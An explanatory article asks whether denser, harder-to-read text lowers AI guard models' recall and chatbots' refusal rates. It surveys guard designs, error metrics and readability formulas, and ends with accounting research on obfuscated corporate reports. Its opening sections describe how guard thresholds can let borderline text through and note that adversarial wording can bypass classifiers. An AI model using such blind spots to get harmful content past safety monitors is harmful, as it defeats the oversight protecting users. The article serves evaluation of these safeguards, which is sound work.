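# Text complexity and the accuracy of AI safety classifiers

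## What is the suspected weakness, and which systems does it concern?

Companies that run AI chatbots use two main safeguards against harmful requests. The first is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless. Engineers usually call it a guard model when it screens a chatbot's traffic. The second is refusal, where the chatbot itself declines to carry out a request. Both should depend on a text's meaning, regardless of its wording.

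The suspicion is that both work less well as text becomes harder to read. Text complexity here means how demanding the vocabulary and sentence structure are, and how much each line contains. It is separate from the difficulty of the subject, since a good teacher can explain nuclear fission in short words. Researchers have long estimated reading difficulty with simple formulas, and accounting scholars have used such formulas to ask whether companies bury bad news in dense reports. The same worry applies to a machine that screens text, even when nobody is hiding anything, because many people write dense prose out of habit.

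### How the two safeguards reach a decision

A guard model can check the prompt before the chatbot answers (an input guard) or the answer before the user sees it (an output guard). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that an output guard can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. An output guard often reads both texts. For example, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the template for judging a response with the guard model Llama Guard 4 includes the user's message as context. "Complex text" could therefore refer to the prompt or the answer. One may be complex when the other is plain, so a test has to specify which of the two it varied.

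The decision itself is easiest to see in Shieldstral, a guard from the French company Mistral AI. As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shieldstral*, the model receives an instruction that sets the strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the document to judge. It then computes one number for the answer "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

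$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two numbers, and a threshold of 0.5 turns the score into a label. A change in wording can therefore shift the score without changing the label. Suppose a harder phrasing shrinks the gap by 1.5 for each of two texts. A harmful text that started with a gap of 4 drops from a score of 0.98 to 0.92, and the guard still flags it. A borderline text that started with a gap of 1 drops from 0.73 to 0.38, and the guard lets it through. An operator can also move the threshold or rank texts by score, which Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents as an advantage over guards that give only a label.

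Many guards give only a label. Llama Guard 4 prints "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories of harm. Qwen3Guard, introduced in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), adds a third label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, objects that text labels leave no threshold to tune. This is less of a problem for a model with downloadable weights, because whoever runs it can read the probability of each word it prints. But a tester who has only the labels will miss any shift in probability that doesn't change the label.

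Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a label. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI (2025) describes two models that reason from a written policy supplied by the operator. Because this is slow, OpenAI's internal version first uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content worth assessing. If a small classifier misses a densely worded text, the reasoning model never assesses it.

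Refusal works differently, because the chatbot has no separate score or threshold for it. The chatbot generates a reply, and a person or another classifier must judge whether that reply is a refusal. How often a chatbot refuses depends heavily on its training. The Qwen Team showed this by training Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. When the reward depended only on safety, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusing, the rate was only 5.3%, but WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, judged 98.1% of the responses safe. A larger Qwen model, used as a second judge, put that figure at 86.5%. A chatbot can therefore answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing it, and a drop in refusals on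 complex prompts is a problem only if harmful answers replace them.

Harmful prompts usually don't lead to harmful answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven chatbots. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the chatbots. When an input guard misses a complex harmful prompt, the chatbot behind it may well refuse to answer.

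### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard screens 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, with these made-up results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Over-refusal is the chatbot's equivalent error of declining a harmless request. Artificial Analysis also uses "over-refusal" for a guard's false positives, but the two errors come from different models and need separate counts.

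Makers of guards mostly report F1 rather than recall and the false-positive rate. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. In the table, precision is 90 of 135, or 67%, and F1 is 77%. But F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. If the same guard were tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would rise to 92%. So if the complex texts in a test set are harmful less often than the plain ones, F1 will be lower for them even when the guard handles both equally well. Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore safer measures for this comparison.

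A guard's false-positive rate also depends on the test set. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library for running guards, lists a rate for *WildGuard* of 1.2% on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain words that often occur in unsafe requests. On OR-Bench, another collection of prompts for testing false positives, the rate is 78.9%. For Llama Guard 3, Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* lists 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench. The increase is much larger for WildGuard, so one guard's results can't be used to predict another's.

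Average recall can also hide poor performance on complex texts. If a guard has 95% recall on 900 harmful texts in plain wording and 60% recall on 100 in complex wording, it catches 855 plus 60, so its overall recall is 91.5%. Yet it misses complex texts at eight times the rate of plain ones, and the complex tenth of the data accounts for 40 of its 85 misses. Even if recall on the complex texts fell to 30%, overall recall would still be 88.5%.

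Real guard models are less accurate on some kinds of text than others, at least when the text is grouped by language. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists a recall of 69% on English responses and an average of 43% across seven other languages. This gap is visible because Meta divided its results by language, and a gap between plain and complex English would not be visible until someone divided results by complexity.

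### The hypothesis and its weaker relatives

The falsifiable hypothesis is that, among harmful texts with the same harm, topic and length, a guard's recall or a chatbot's rate of correct refusal falls as text complexity rises.

The conditions are harder to meet than they look. For example, "How do I open my neighbour's front door without the key?" could be rewritten as "By what procedure might one obtain ingress to an adjacent resident's principal entrance absent its key?" The harm and topic are the same, but the second version has nearly half again as many words, so a guard might miss it because of its length rather than its complexity. To refute the hypothesis for a particular guard, a tester would need many pairs of matched length that human readers agree ask for the same thing. Recall would have to stay level across the two versions, in a sample large enough to reveal a drop of a few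 points. The result could also differ between guards.

The hypothesis is about missed harm, but false positives matter too. If recall and the false-positive rate both fall on complex text, the guard flags such text less often, whether or not it is harmful, and its threshold may simply be wrong for that text. If recall falls but the false-positive rate does not, the problem is more serious, because the guard has become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

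Three nearby claims are easier to support, and it's easy to slide from one of them to the hypothesis without noticing.

Verdicts can change with wording without showing a trend. If a rewrite makes a guard miss five harmful texts that it used to catch, and catch five that it used to miss, ten verdicts have changed but recall is the same. Guard developers already work on sensitivity to wording. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not treat a word like "make" as a sign of harm, but both prompts in that pair are equally easy to read. Calvi and colleagues varied the phrasing of Shieldstral's instructions and questions, and the layout around each document. This helps when operators word their policies differently, but it doesn't train the model to read difficult documents.

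Complex topics may also be harder to judge, however they are worded. Meta warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, which Llama Guard 4 might lack. OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for "more complex risks". Both remarks concern the subject matter. A guard that fails on technical questions about toxins may lack knowledge of chemistry, in which case it would also fail on the same questions written in short sentences.

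Deliberate disguise can also get harmful text past a classifier, and Meta acknowledges that adversarial attacks could bypass Llama Guard 4. But an attacker tries many wordings and keeps whichever succeeds, which may be a role-play or a code word in simple English. A successful attack therefore shows that the classifier can be evaded, but not whether its recall falls steadily as ordinary prose gets denser.

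### Guard models in use in late 2026

The table lists guards that are current in late 2026 and shows how each maker divides its accuracy results. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of the guards are recent. NVIDIA released its newest in June 2026, according to its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), and Mistral AI announced Shieldstral that August. Llama Guard 4 is older, and NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) lists its release date as 29 April 2025.

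| Guard model | Maker | Size | Verdict | Accuracy results divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 billion | Score from 0 to 1 | Test set, language, text or image |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | Safe or unsafe, with optional reasoning | Test set, policy area |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 and 120 billion | Reasoning, then a label | Test set |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen Team | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Test set, language |
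| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Safe, or unsafe with category codes | English, other languages, images |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 billion | Yes or no to a stated criterion | (no accuracy breakdown) |

None of the makers breaks down its main results by text difficulty. IBM gives no accuracy breakdown at all in its documentation for the Granite Guardian family, though it warns that it trained and tested the models only on English. Artificial Analysis ran most of these guards, along with WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several models in the comparison. It sampled prompts of different lengths to measure speed, but reported accuracy only by test set.

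NVIDIA has published figures that are relevant to this question, although they were not meant to test it. It estimated false positive rates on three collections of questions with images, all of which it assumed to be harmless. The rate was 3% on MMMU, which consists of college-level problems, and 0.1% on AI2D, which uses diagrams from school science. A difference in this direction would be expected for harmless text under the hypothesis. But the collections differ in topic and pictures as much as in prose, and the highest rate, 6%, was on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents.

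The other figures come from the Qwen Team, which took prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety test set, had reasoning models answer them, and asked human annotators to label the reasoning and answers. The team describes this material as often informal, unstructured and lengthy. WildGuard's F1 was 13 points lower on it than on the ordinary BeaverTails responses (71.4 against 84.4), and Llama Guard 4's was 9 points lower. However, Llama Guard 3's was 4 points higher, and the scores of four other guards from outside the Qwen Team changed by less than 2 points. If difficult text made guard models less accurate in general, a more consistent drop would be likely. Length, style and perhaps the share of harmful items all differed between the two sets, so even the two large drops could have causes unrelated to complexity.

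## How is the difficulty of a text measured?

To measure text complexity, researchers usually start with a readability formula, an equation that estimates reading difficulty from features that are easy to count. The best-known formulas are between 50 and 80 years old. They combine sentence length with the length or familiarity of the words, and do not account for the text's meaning.

### Three formulas and a worked example

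Rudolf Flesch, who campaigned for plain English, published the Flesch Reading Ease score in 1948. Higher scores mean easier text: 60 to 70 is plain English, and 30 to 50 is difficult. In 1975 a research team working for the US Navy turned the same two counts into a school grade, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. *Classroom AI* (2026), a paper on language models as teachers, gives the two formulas as follows:

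$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Robert Gunning, an American businessman who had worked in newspaper and textbook publishing, devised the Fog index in 1952. It replaces the syllable count with a count of "complex" words, which have three or more syllables. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) writes it this way:

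$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times \left( \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100 \times \frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}} \right)$$

A Fog index of 12 corresponds to the last year of US high school.

The sentence "The shop may close if the rent goes up again" has 10 words and 11 syllables, since every word except "again" has one syllable. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.1 − 15.59, or about 1.3. It has no complex words, so its Gunning fog index is 0.4 × 10, or 4.

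A consultant might give the same warning as "Discontinuation of retail operations is a foreseeable consequence of additional rental escalation". This sentence has 12 words and 33 syllables, or 2.75 syllables per word. Its grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 2.75 − 15.59, or about 21.5. Six of the 12 words are complex, so Fog is 0.4 × (12 + 50), or 24.8. Reading Ease drops from about 104 to −38. School grades don't go as high as 21, so the score only shows that the sentence is very hard by this measure. Of the 20-grade difference between the two versions, sentence length accounts for 0.8 and syllables per word account for the rest.

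Three other formulas are common:

- SMOG takes the square root of the number of words with three or more syllables in 30 sentences.
- Dale–Chall uses sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones, which has about 3,000 words in its current version.
- Coleman–Liau counts letters and sentences per 100 words, so a program doesn't have to guess how anything is pronounced.

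### The readers behind the numbers

*Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) based the constants in the Flesch–Kincaid formula on tests of 531 Navy enlisted personnel, most of them recent high-school graduates. The researchers took 18 passages from training manuals, averaging 170 words each, deleted every fifth word and asked the sailors to fill the gaps, a method called a cloze test. Each sailor also took a standard reading test. A passage was rated "grade 9", for example, if half of the sailors who read at that grade filled at least 35% of its gaps correctly. The researchers then used regression to find the constants that best predicted these grades from sentence length and syllables.

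The Navy report says that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but its own results suggest a larger error. Even on the 18 passages that the team used to fit the formula, its grades differ from the measured ones by an average of 2.1, and only 5 passages come within one grade. The formula put a passage on when to salute at grade 9.3, while the grade measured from sailors' answers was 5.8, perhaps because they already knew when to salute. It underestimated the difficulty of a passage on fiber rope, giving it a grade of 11.8 when the measured grade was 16.1.

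Older readability formulas are based on children's test results. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Flesch's remark that data on how easily adults read would be "far better", but that nobody had any. The Fog index has even less empirical support. According to Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, nobody derived its constants by regression, so its grades are closer to a rule of thumb.

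### What the formulas miss

Word length is often a poor stand-in for word familiarity. Ehara analysed about 98,000 English words, weighting each by how often people use it. Whether a word has three or more syllables, the test in the Fog index, explained only 17% of the variation in word rarity, while whether it is missing from the Dale–Chall list explained 53%. The list works much like a frequency cut-off, even though its makers built it from children's judgements of which words they knew. Across 500 documents from 15 genres, average syllables per word had almost no relation to average word rarity (a correlation of 0.10). Ehara attributes this to technical prose using long words that are common within its own field.

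The first two sentences in this table show the problem. Few readers know what a wright, an adze and a weir are, but Flesch–Kincaid puts the sentence with those words below first grade, and Fog puts it at about third grade. The sentence about the grandmother contains only words that children know, but it scores at college level.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
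| The wright left his adze by the weir | 8 | 8 | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| My grandmother telephoned everybody about the birthday party | 8 | 18 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| The dog that the man my aunt met owns barks | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| My aunt met a man who owns a dog that barks | 11 | 11 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The Fog score for the grandmother sentence also depends on how compound words are treated. Gunning's rules leave them out, so a person following the rules would skip "grandmother" and "everybody" and get 8.2, while a program that only counts syllables gives 18.2.

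The other two sentences differ in dependency distance, which is how far apart grammatically linked words are. In the tangled version, seven words separate "dog" from its verb "barks", so a reader has to remember the dog while working out the part about the man and the aunt. In the plain version, only one word does. The formulas rate the tangled version as slightly easier because it is one word shorter.

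Cohesion is how clearly each sentence connects to the ones around it. One way to estimate it is to count the words that neighbouring sentences share. Readability formulas can't measure cohesion, so shuffling a report's sentences wouldn't change its score.

Lexical diversity measures how little a text repeats its words. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total, but that ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, instead use MTLD, the average length of the stretches over which the ratio stays above 0.72. Diversity is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since a shopping list may be easy to read even if it never repeats a word, and a contract can be hard to read even though it repeats "the indemnifying party" on every page.

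Perplexity comes from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and these multiply to give a probability *p* for the whole text. For a text of *n* words,

$$\text{perplexity} = p^{-1/n}$$

If the model gives every word a 1 in 32 chance, perplexity is 32. Researchers also use surprisal, the logarithm of the same quantity, which here is 5 bits per word. Unlike the formulas, perplexity depends on word order. "Again up goes rent the if close may shop the" still scores grade 1.3 and Fog 4, but almost every word would be unexpected. Conversely, famous texts can get a high grade but have low perplexity. For example, the US Declaration of Independence opens with a very long sentence, but a model trained on many copies of it can predict most of the words.

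### Measures that move in opposite directions

Measures of difficulty also disagree across large collections of text. Lin and colleagues analysed 21.36 million abstracts of scientific papers from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 the vocabulary became markedly harder, with longer words and more nouns and adjectives, while the sentences became shorter and simpler. The same two changes appeared when the team had language models polish 1,000 older abstracts. Whether these abstracts became "more complex" therefore depends on the measure. In a formula that adds word difficulty and sentence length together, the changes partly cancel out. For example, in the Flesch–Kincaid formula, one fewer word per sentence offsets about three extra syllables per hundred words.

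Length can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly from research backgrounds, a slider that changed the complexity of a chatbot's answers. When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter answers. The researchers then asked several language models for five versions of an answer, from least to most complex. DeepSeek-V3.1 made its answers longer at every step for 99% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on jargon, increased the share of words not on the Dale–Chall list at every step for only 46%. Some of the longer answers were easier because the model had used the extra words to explain a term.

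Panigrahi and August set aside Flesch Reading Ease as unreliable, although its scores followed much the same trends as jargon in their data. The 2025 survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* also warns that the Flesch formulas can mislead people who use them to judge simplified text.

Scales for language learners also match the formulas only roughly. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2023), in *Flesch or Fumble?*, used 300 texts graded on the CEFR, a European scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Average Flesch–Kincaid grades rose from 3.3 at A2 to 9.9 at C2, but were almost the same at B1 (6.8) and B2 (6.9), which teachers treat as different stages.

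### How well do the scores predict real reading?

The most thorough test of difficulty scores so far is an eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues. They recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, both native and non-native speakers of English, reading paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles. Language teachers had rewritten each paragraph in simpler English, and each participant saw one of the two versions at random. Native speakers spent about 12 milliseconds less per word on the simpler versions, and non-native speakers about 32 milliseconds less. The researchers then tested whether the drop in a text's difficulty score predicted how much easier it became to read, measured by time spent on words, words skipped and backward eye movements.

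Most readability scores are weak predictors of a text's difficulty. Across 20 scoring methods, including Flesch, Fog, two commercial systems and grade ratings from six language models, the correlations were low and often not statistically significant. Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau did best among the old formulas, but word length and word frequency generally did better, and surprisal tended to do best. Dependency distance was also a weak predictor. Sentences with long dependencies can still be hard to read, but they are rare in newspapers.

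In this study, most of the scoring methods, especially the old formulas, seemed to work better when the researchers compared different paragraphs instead of two versions of the same one. This is probably because the scores partly reflect topic. A tester who sorted harmful prompts by Fog could therefore be sorting them by subject, with chemistry in the top band and insults in the bottom one. Topic would then be a confounder, a third factor that varies with complexity and could itself cause the classifier's errors.

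The study covers only English news and adult readers, and it measures ease of reading rather than understanding. Adult native speakers often get almost the same comprehension scores on texts that differ clearly in reading ease.

### Short prompts, lists and code

The formulas use averages, which are unreliable for short texts. Gunning's instructions are for passages of around 100 words, and the SMOG constants are set for 30 sentences, but many chatbot prompts are a single sentence. One extra syllable raises the Flesch–Kincaid grade by 0.07 in a 170-word passage, like those in the Navy study, but by 1.2 in a 10-word prompt. The Fog index is even more sensitive. Changing "again" to "tomorrow" in the sentence about the shop's rent going up doubles its Fog score from 4 to 8, although no reader would find the new sentence twice as hard.

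Lists cause a different problem, because it is unclear where their sentences end. Suppose a packing list has 30 one-syllable items ("socks", "soap", "hat") on separate lines with no full stops. A program gives the list a grade of 7.9 if it treats the whole list as one sentence, and −3.4 if it treats each line as a sentence. Code and web addresses are worse, since a program may count a long file name as a single very long word.

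In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Most of the prompts were leaks or reconstructions, and they often ran to thousands of words. By the usual formulas they are difficult texts, with Fog scores of 12.8 to 15.4 and Reading Ease between 39 and 49. But two programs ranked the prompts very differently by sentence length (a rank correlation of 0.20), because they split lists, code and markup differently. That makes the Fog scores doubtful, since sentence length is one of the formula's two terms.

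The share of difficult words fell as the prompts grew longer, from roughly 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest (a rank correlation of −0.77). Patsakis and colleagues conclude that the extra length is mostly repetitive instructions for using tools, written in plain vocabulary. This is plausible, but the counting method could also contribute. If a program counts each difficult word only once, the share will shrink in any long, repetitive document. Either way, length is a poor measure of complexity in this kind of text.

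### From human readers to models

A readability score roughly predicts how well a person would cope with a text. It was derived without testing any machine, and there is no obvious reason why a guard model should struggle with the same things as a sailor tested in 1974. A formula that counts syllables rates "escalation" as harder than "adze", but a model trained on a large part of the internet has seen "escalation" many times and may have seen "adze" far less often.

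Perplexity is an alternative measure computed from a language model's predictions, so it depends on which model is used. Gruteke Klein and colleagues computed surprisal with 32 language models and found that the better a model was at predicting text, the less well its surprisal tracked human reading. The effect was much weaker when they compared two versions of the same text. A text's difficulty for people is therefore related to its predictability for a strong model but distinct from it, and neither is the same as how hard it is to judge whether the text is harmful. A guard model could assign a sentence a very low probability and still label it correctly.

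The scores are still useful for describing texts. Fog is easy to compute, and one program with one set of counting rules always gives the same text the same score. If a guard's recall fell steadily as the same harmful requests were rewritten to have higher Fog scores, that would be a finding about the guard, regardless of how well Fog predicts difficulty for people. But the scores wouldn't show whether rare words, long sentences or something else had caused the drop. If recall stayed level, the guard might still fail on sentences built like the one about the dog, which the Fog index rates among the easiest.

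## Does hard-to-read corporate language hide bad news?

For about two decades, accounting scholars have used the Fog index and similar scores to look for concealment, mainly in the annual reports (10-Ks) that public companies in the US file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC adopted rules on plain English in 1998, and the investor Warren Buffett wrote a preface to its handbook on the subject. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) quotes Buffett's guesses about why he had so often been unable to understand filings. Perhaps readers lacked the technical knowledge, perhaps the writer didn't understand the subject, or perhaps the company didn't want anyone else to understand it. A filing can score as equally hard to read in all three cases, so researchers have had to look for other evidence to distinguish them.

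### Li's study of annual reports

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, ran the first large test. It drew on an idea from Robert Bloomfield, another accounting scholar, who argued that share prices reflect information less fully when it is harder to extract. A manager with bad news would then gain by making it hard to extract.

Li's 2006 draft of the paper covers 55,719 annual reports that companies filed between 1994 and 2004. Most earlier studies had covered 50 companies or fewer. Li used a program to remove the tables and headings, then computed the Fog index and word count of the remaining text. The average Fog was 19.4, and a score of 18 or higher is usually considered unreadable. Editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2. The median report had about 23,000 words.

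Li found that companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores, even after controlling for size, age, industry and several signs of a complicated business, but the difference in Fog was tiny. A company at the 75th percentile of earnings, which earned 11% of its assets, scored 0.05 lower than one at the 25th percentile, which roughly broke even. That is equivalent to one word fewer in every eight sentences. Companies that made a loss scored only 0.16 higher than those that made a profit. The link was more than three times as strong in Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the section where managers explain the year's results in their own words, but the same difference in earnings still corresponded to less than 0.2 of a Fog point.

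The larger result concerns earnings persistence, or how much of this year's profit carries over to the next. If persistence is 0.8, an extra $10 million of profit this year predicts an extra $8 million next year. Among profitable companies, Li found that persistence was 0.05 lower at the 75th percentile of Fog (20.16) than at the 25th (18.44). In the example, the prediction would drop from $8 million to $7.5 million. This effect is about as large as that of accruals (income and costs that a company books before any cash changes hands), which accountants already treated as a warning sign. Over two years, the drop in persistence was 0.07.

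So companies whose good results were about to fade wrote slightly denser reports. If managers were using dense prose to hide bad news, companies whose losses were going to last should also have written harder-to-read reports than those whose losses were temporary. Li found no significant evidence of that. Nor did Fog predict share returns over the next four years, as it might have if investors had missed the bad news and found out later. Li called the benefit to managers a puzzle. The University of Michigan opened its press release, *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, by saying that such reports are "hiding something", but Li wrote only that managers may be choosing readability for this purpose.

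### Bad news may take more explaining

Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, assessed several explanations for Li's results and examined three years of one company's annual reports to see what made them long and hard to read. The main alternative to concealment is that a company's problems take more words to describe. Loughran and McDonald (2023), in *Measuring Firm Complexity*, summarise Bloomfield as arguing that companies facing adversity write longer reports to explain their losses.

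For example, a retailer with steady sales can report them in a sentence, while one that has closed 40 shops has to describe the leases, the redundancy payments and the new terms from its bank. The same reasoning could also explain the result on persistence. A company that made its profit by selling its headquarters must explain the sale, and it can't repeat that sale the next year. Its report would be dense and its profit would fade, even if its managers wrote as clearly as they could.

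Some of Li's own findings fit this account. Fog was higher for companies with volatile earnings, recent acquisitions or large one-off charges. Average Fog also fell after the plain-English rules of 1998, then rose above its old level after 2002. Li wondered whether the rise was caused by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting. If so, the law made reports harder to read regardless of how well the company was doing.

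Li tried to rule out the alternative. The results were similar among companies with no one-off items, and when Li compared each company with itself over time. They were stronger where executives held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to gain from delaying bad news. This is the study's best evidence of intent, though it is indirect. Young technology companies, for instance, may grant many options and also have profits that are hard to explain.

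Li also counted certain kinds of words in the MD&A, drawing on psychological research on lying. Among profitable companies, heavier use of words like "because" was associated with profits that faded sooner. This is as consistent with explanation as with concealment. Other counts contradicted the theory. Liars in the psychology experiments used fewer words such as "I" and "except", but companies with low earnings used more.

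Aghamolla and Smith also cite a 2005 survey of executives in which some chief financial officers admitted that they did not mind "fuzziness" when disclosing bad news. But the survey doesn't show how much of the difference in Fog comes from managers who tolerate unclear wording.

### Separating information from obfuscation

Corporate language can be complex because the subject is complex or because the company wants to obscure something, and a single complexity score mixes the two. In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) estimated them separately using companies' quarterly earnings calls, in which managers read out a prepared presentation and then take questions from investment analysts. The sample was 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) summary of the paper for the CFA Institute.

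The method relies on the analysts. They talk about the same business as the managers, on the same call, but have little reason to obscure it. The complexity of their speech can therefore show how much complexity the subject requires. Bushee and colleagues computed Fog separately for the different parts of each call and estimated how managers' Fog varies with analysts' Fog, allowing for other signs of a complex business. In simplified form:

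$$\text{Fog}_{\text{managers}} = a + b \times \text{Fog}_{\text{analysts}} + \text{business controls} + e$$

The information component is the part of the managers' score that the equation predicts. The obfuscation component is the remainder, *e*, which is complexity beyond what the subject seems to need.

In a made-up example with no controls, managers' Fog is typically 4 plus 0.8 times the analysts' Fog. On a drug company's call, the analysts score 14, so the prediction for the managers is 15.2. The managers do score 15.2, so their obfuscation component is zero. On a shoe retailer's call, the managers also score 15.2, but the analysts score only 10. The prediction is therefore 12, and the managers' obfuscation component is 3.2. Someone who looked only at the managers' Fog would consider the two companies equally obscure.

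Bushee and colleagues then compared each component with information asymmetry, the gap between what the best-informed investors know and what everyone else knows. Nobody can observe this gap directly. Arnold reports that they used a measure of illiquidity, meaning how far a share's price moves for a given amount of trading. When people suspect that others know more, they become reluctant to trade, so even small orders move the price.

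More information-type complexity went with less asymmetry, as one would expect if investors were learning from the technical detail. More obfuscation went with more asymmetry, and Arnold associates it with a drop in liquidity of up to 12% at median values. Earlier researchers had found that complex language went with more asymmetry overall, but that result combined the two effects. Some of the complex language used by poorly performing companies was informative rather than obfuscating.

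The benchmark is imperfect because analysts pick up jargon from the managers they question. If needless jargon raises both scores, the calculation will count some obfuscation as information. The remainder also includes anything else that makes managers speak differently from analysts, such as a chief executive's tendency to ramble, so calling it obfuscation is an interpretation. The link with illiquidity supports that interpretation but can't establish what any manager intended.

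### Complex language after good news

Aghamolla and Smith used the same distinction to model how managers choose their wording. In the model, a manager must disclose news in one of three ways. Every investor understands a simple disclosure, but it leaves out detail. A complex informative disclosure includes more detail, which only sophisticated investors can follow. An obfuscated disclosure is complex but contains little information. Everyone can see whether a disclosure is complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell whether a complex one is informative or obfuscated.

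A manager with excellent news wants the market to react as strongly as possible, so the best choice is a complex, informative disclosure. A manager with terrible news wants the weakest possible reaction, and so obfuscates. A manager with moderately bad news is safer writing plainly. Obfuscating would weaken the reaction to the news itself, but sophisticated investors would recognise the obfuscation, assume the news was terrible and mark the shares down. Complexity therefore follows a U-shape, high for excellent and terrible news and low in between.

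Investors in the model can be right to treat complex language as a good sign or a bad one, depending on the version. In one version, managers with moderately bad news write simply, so the share price tends to fall after simple disclosures and rise after complex ones. In another, which requires simple disclosures to be nearly as informative as complex ones, the price falls on average after complex disclosures.

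Aghamolla and Smith found the U-shape in company filings from 1994 to 2019. They sorted the filings into ten groups by how the share price had moved around the earnings announcement. Four measures of complexity, including Fog, were higher in the best and worst groups than in the middle. The pattern was stronger for companies with many institutional investors, who are presumably more sophisticated. The differences are again very small, with average Fog varying by only about 0.15 points across the ten groups. But Li fitted straight lines, and a straight line through a U can come out almost flat, so a weak average link between earnings and Fog doesn't rule out that managers write differently when the news is extreme.

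### The dispute over the Fog index

All of this relies on Fog, which Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, argued does not measure anything useful in a company report. Many of the long words that raise the score in annual reports are everyday business terms. Of roughly 48,000 different complex words in the filings, 52 make up more than a quarter of all complex-word occurrences. The most frequent are "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "including". "The company pays interest under the agreement" has a Fog of 19.9, which is higher than the average annual report, but anyone who reads company accounts would understand it easily.

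Sentence length, the other half of the formula, is a reasonable measure in principle. But Loughran and McDonald point out that it is hard to measure accurately in financial documents. They also doubt that measuring it would reveal much, because companies' annual reports differ so little in style.

Loughran and McDonald proposed using file size instead. Measuring it doesn't require counting syllables or sentences, and any researcher can reproduce the result. Companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after filing, larger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts, which suggests that investors found them harder to value. Loughran and McDonald recommended that the SEC worry less about style and push companies to write concisely. They did not expect the measure to suit other documents, such as news articles or press releases.

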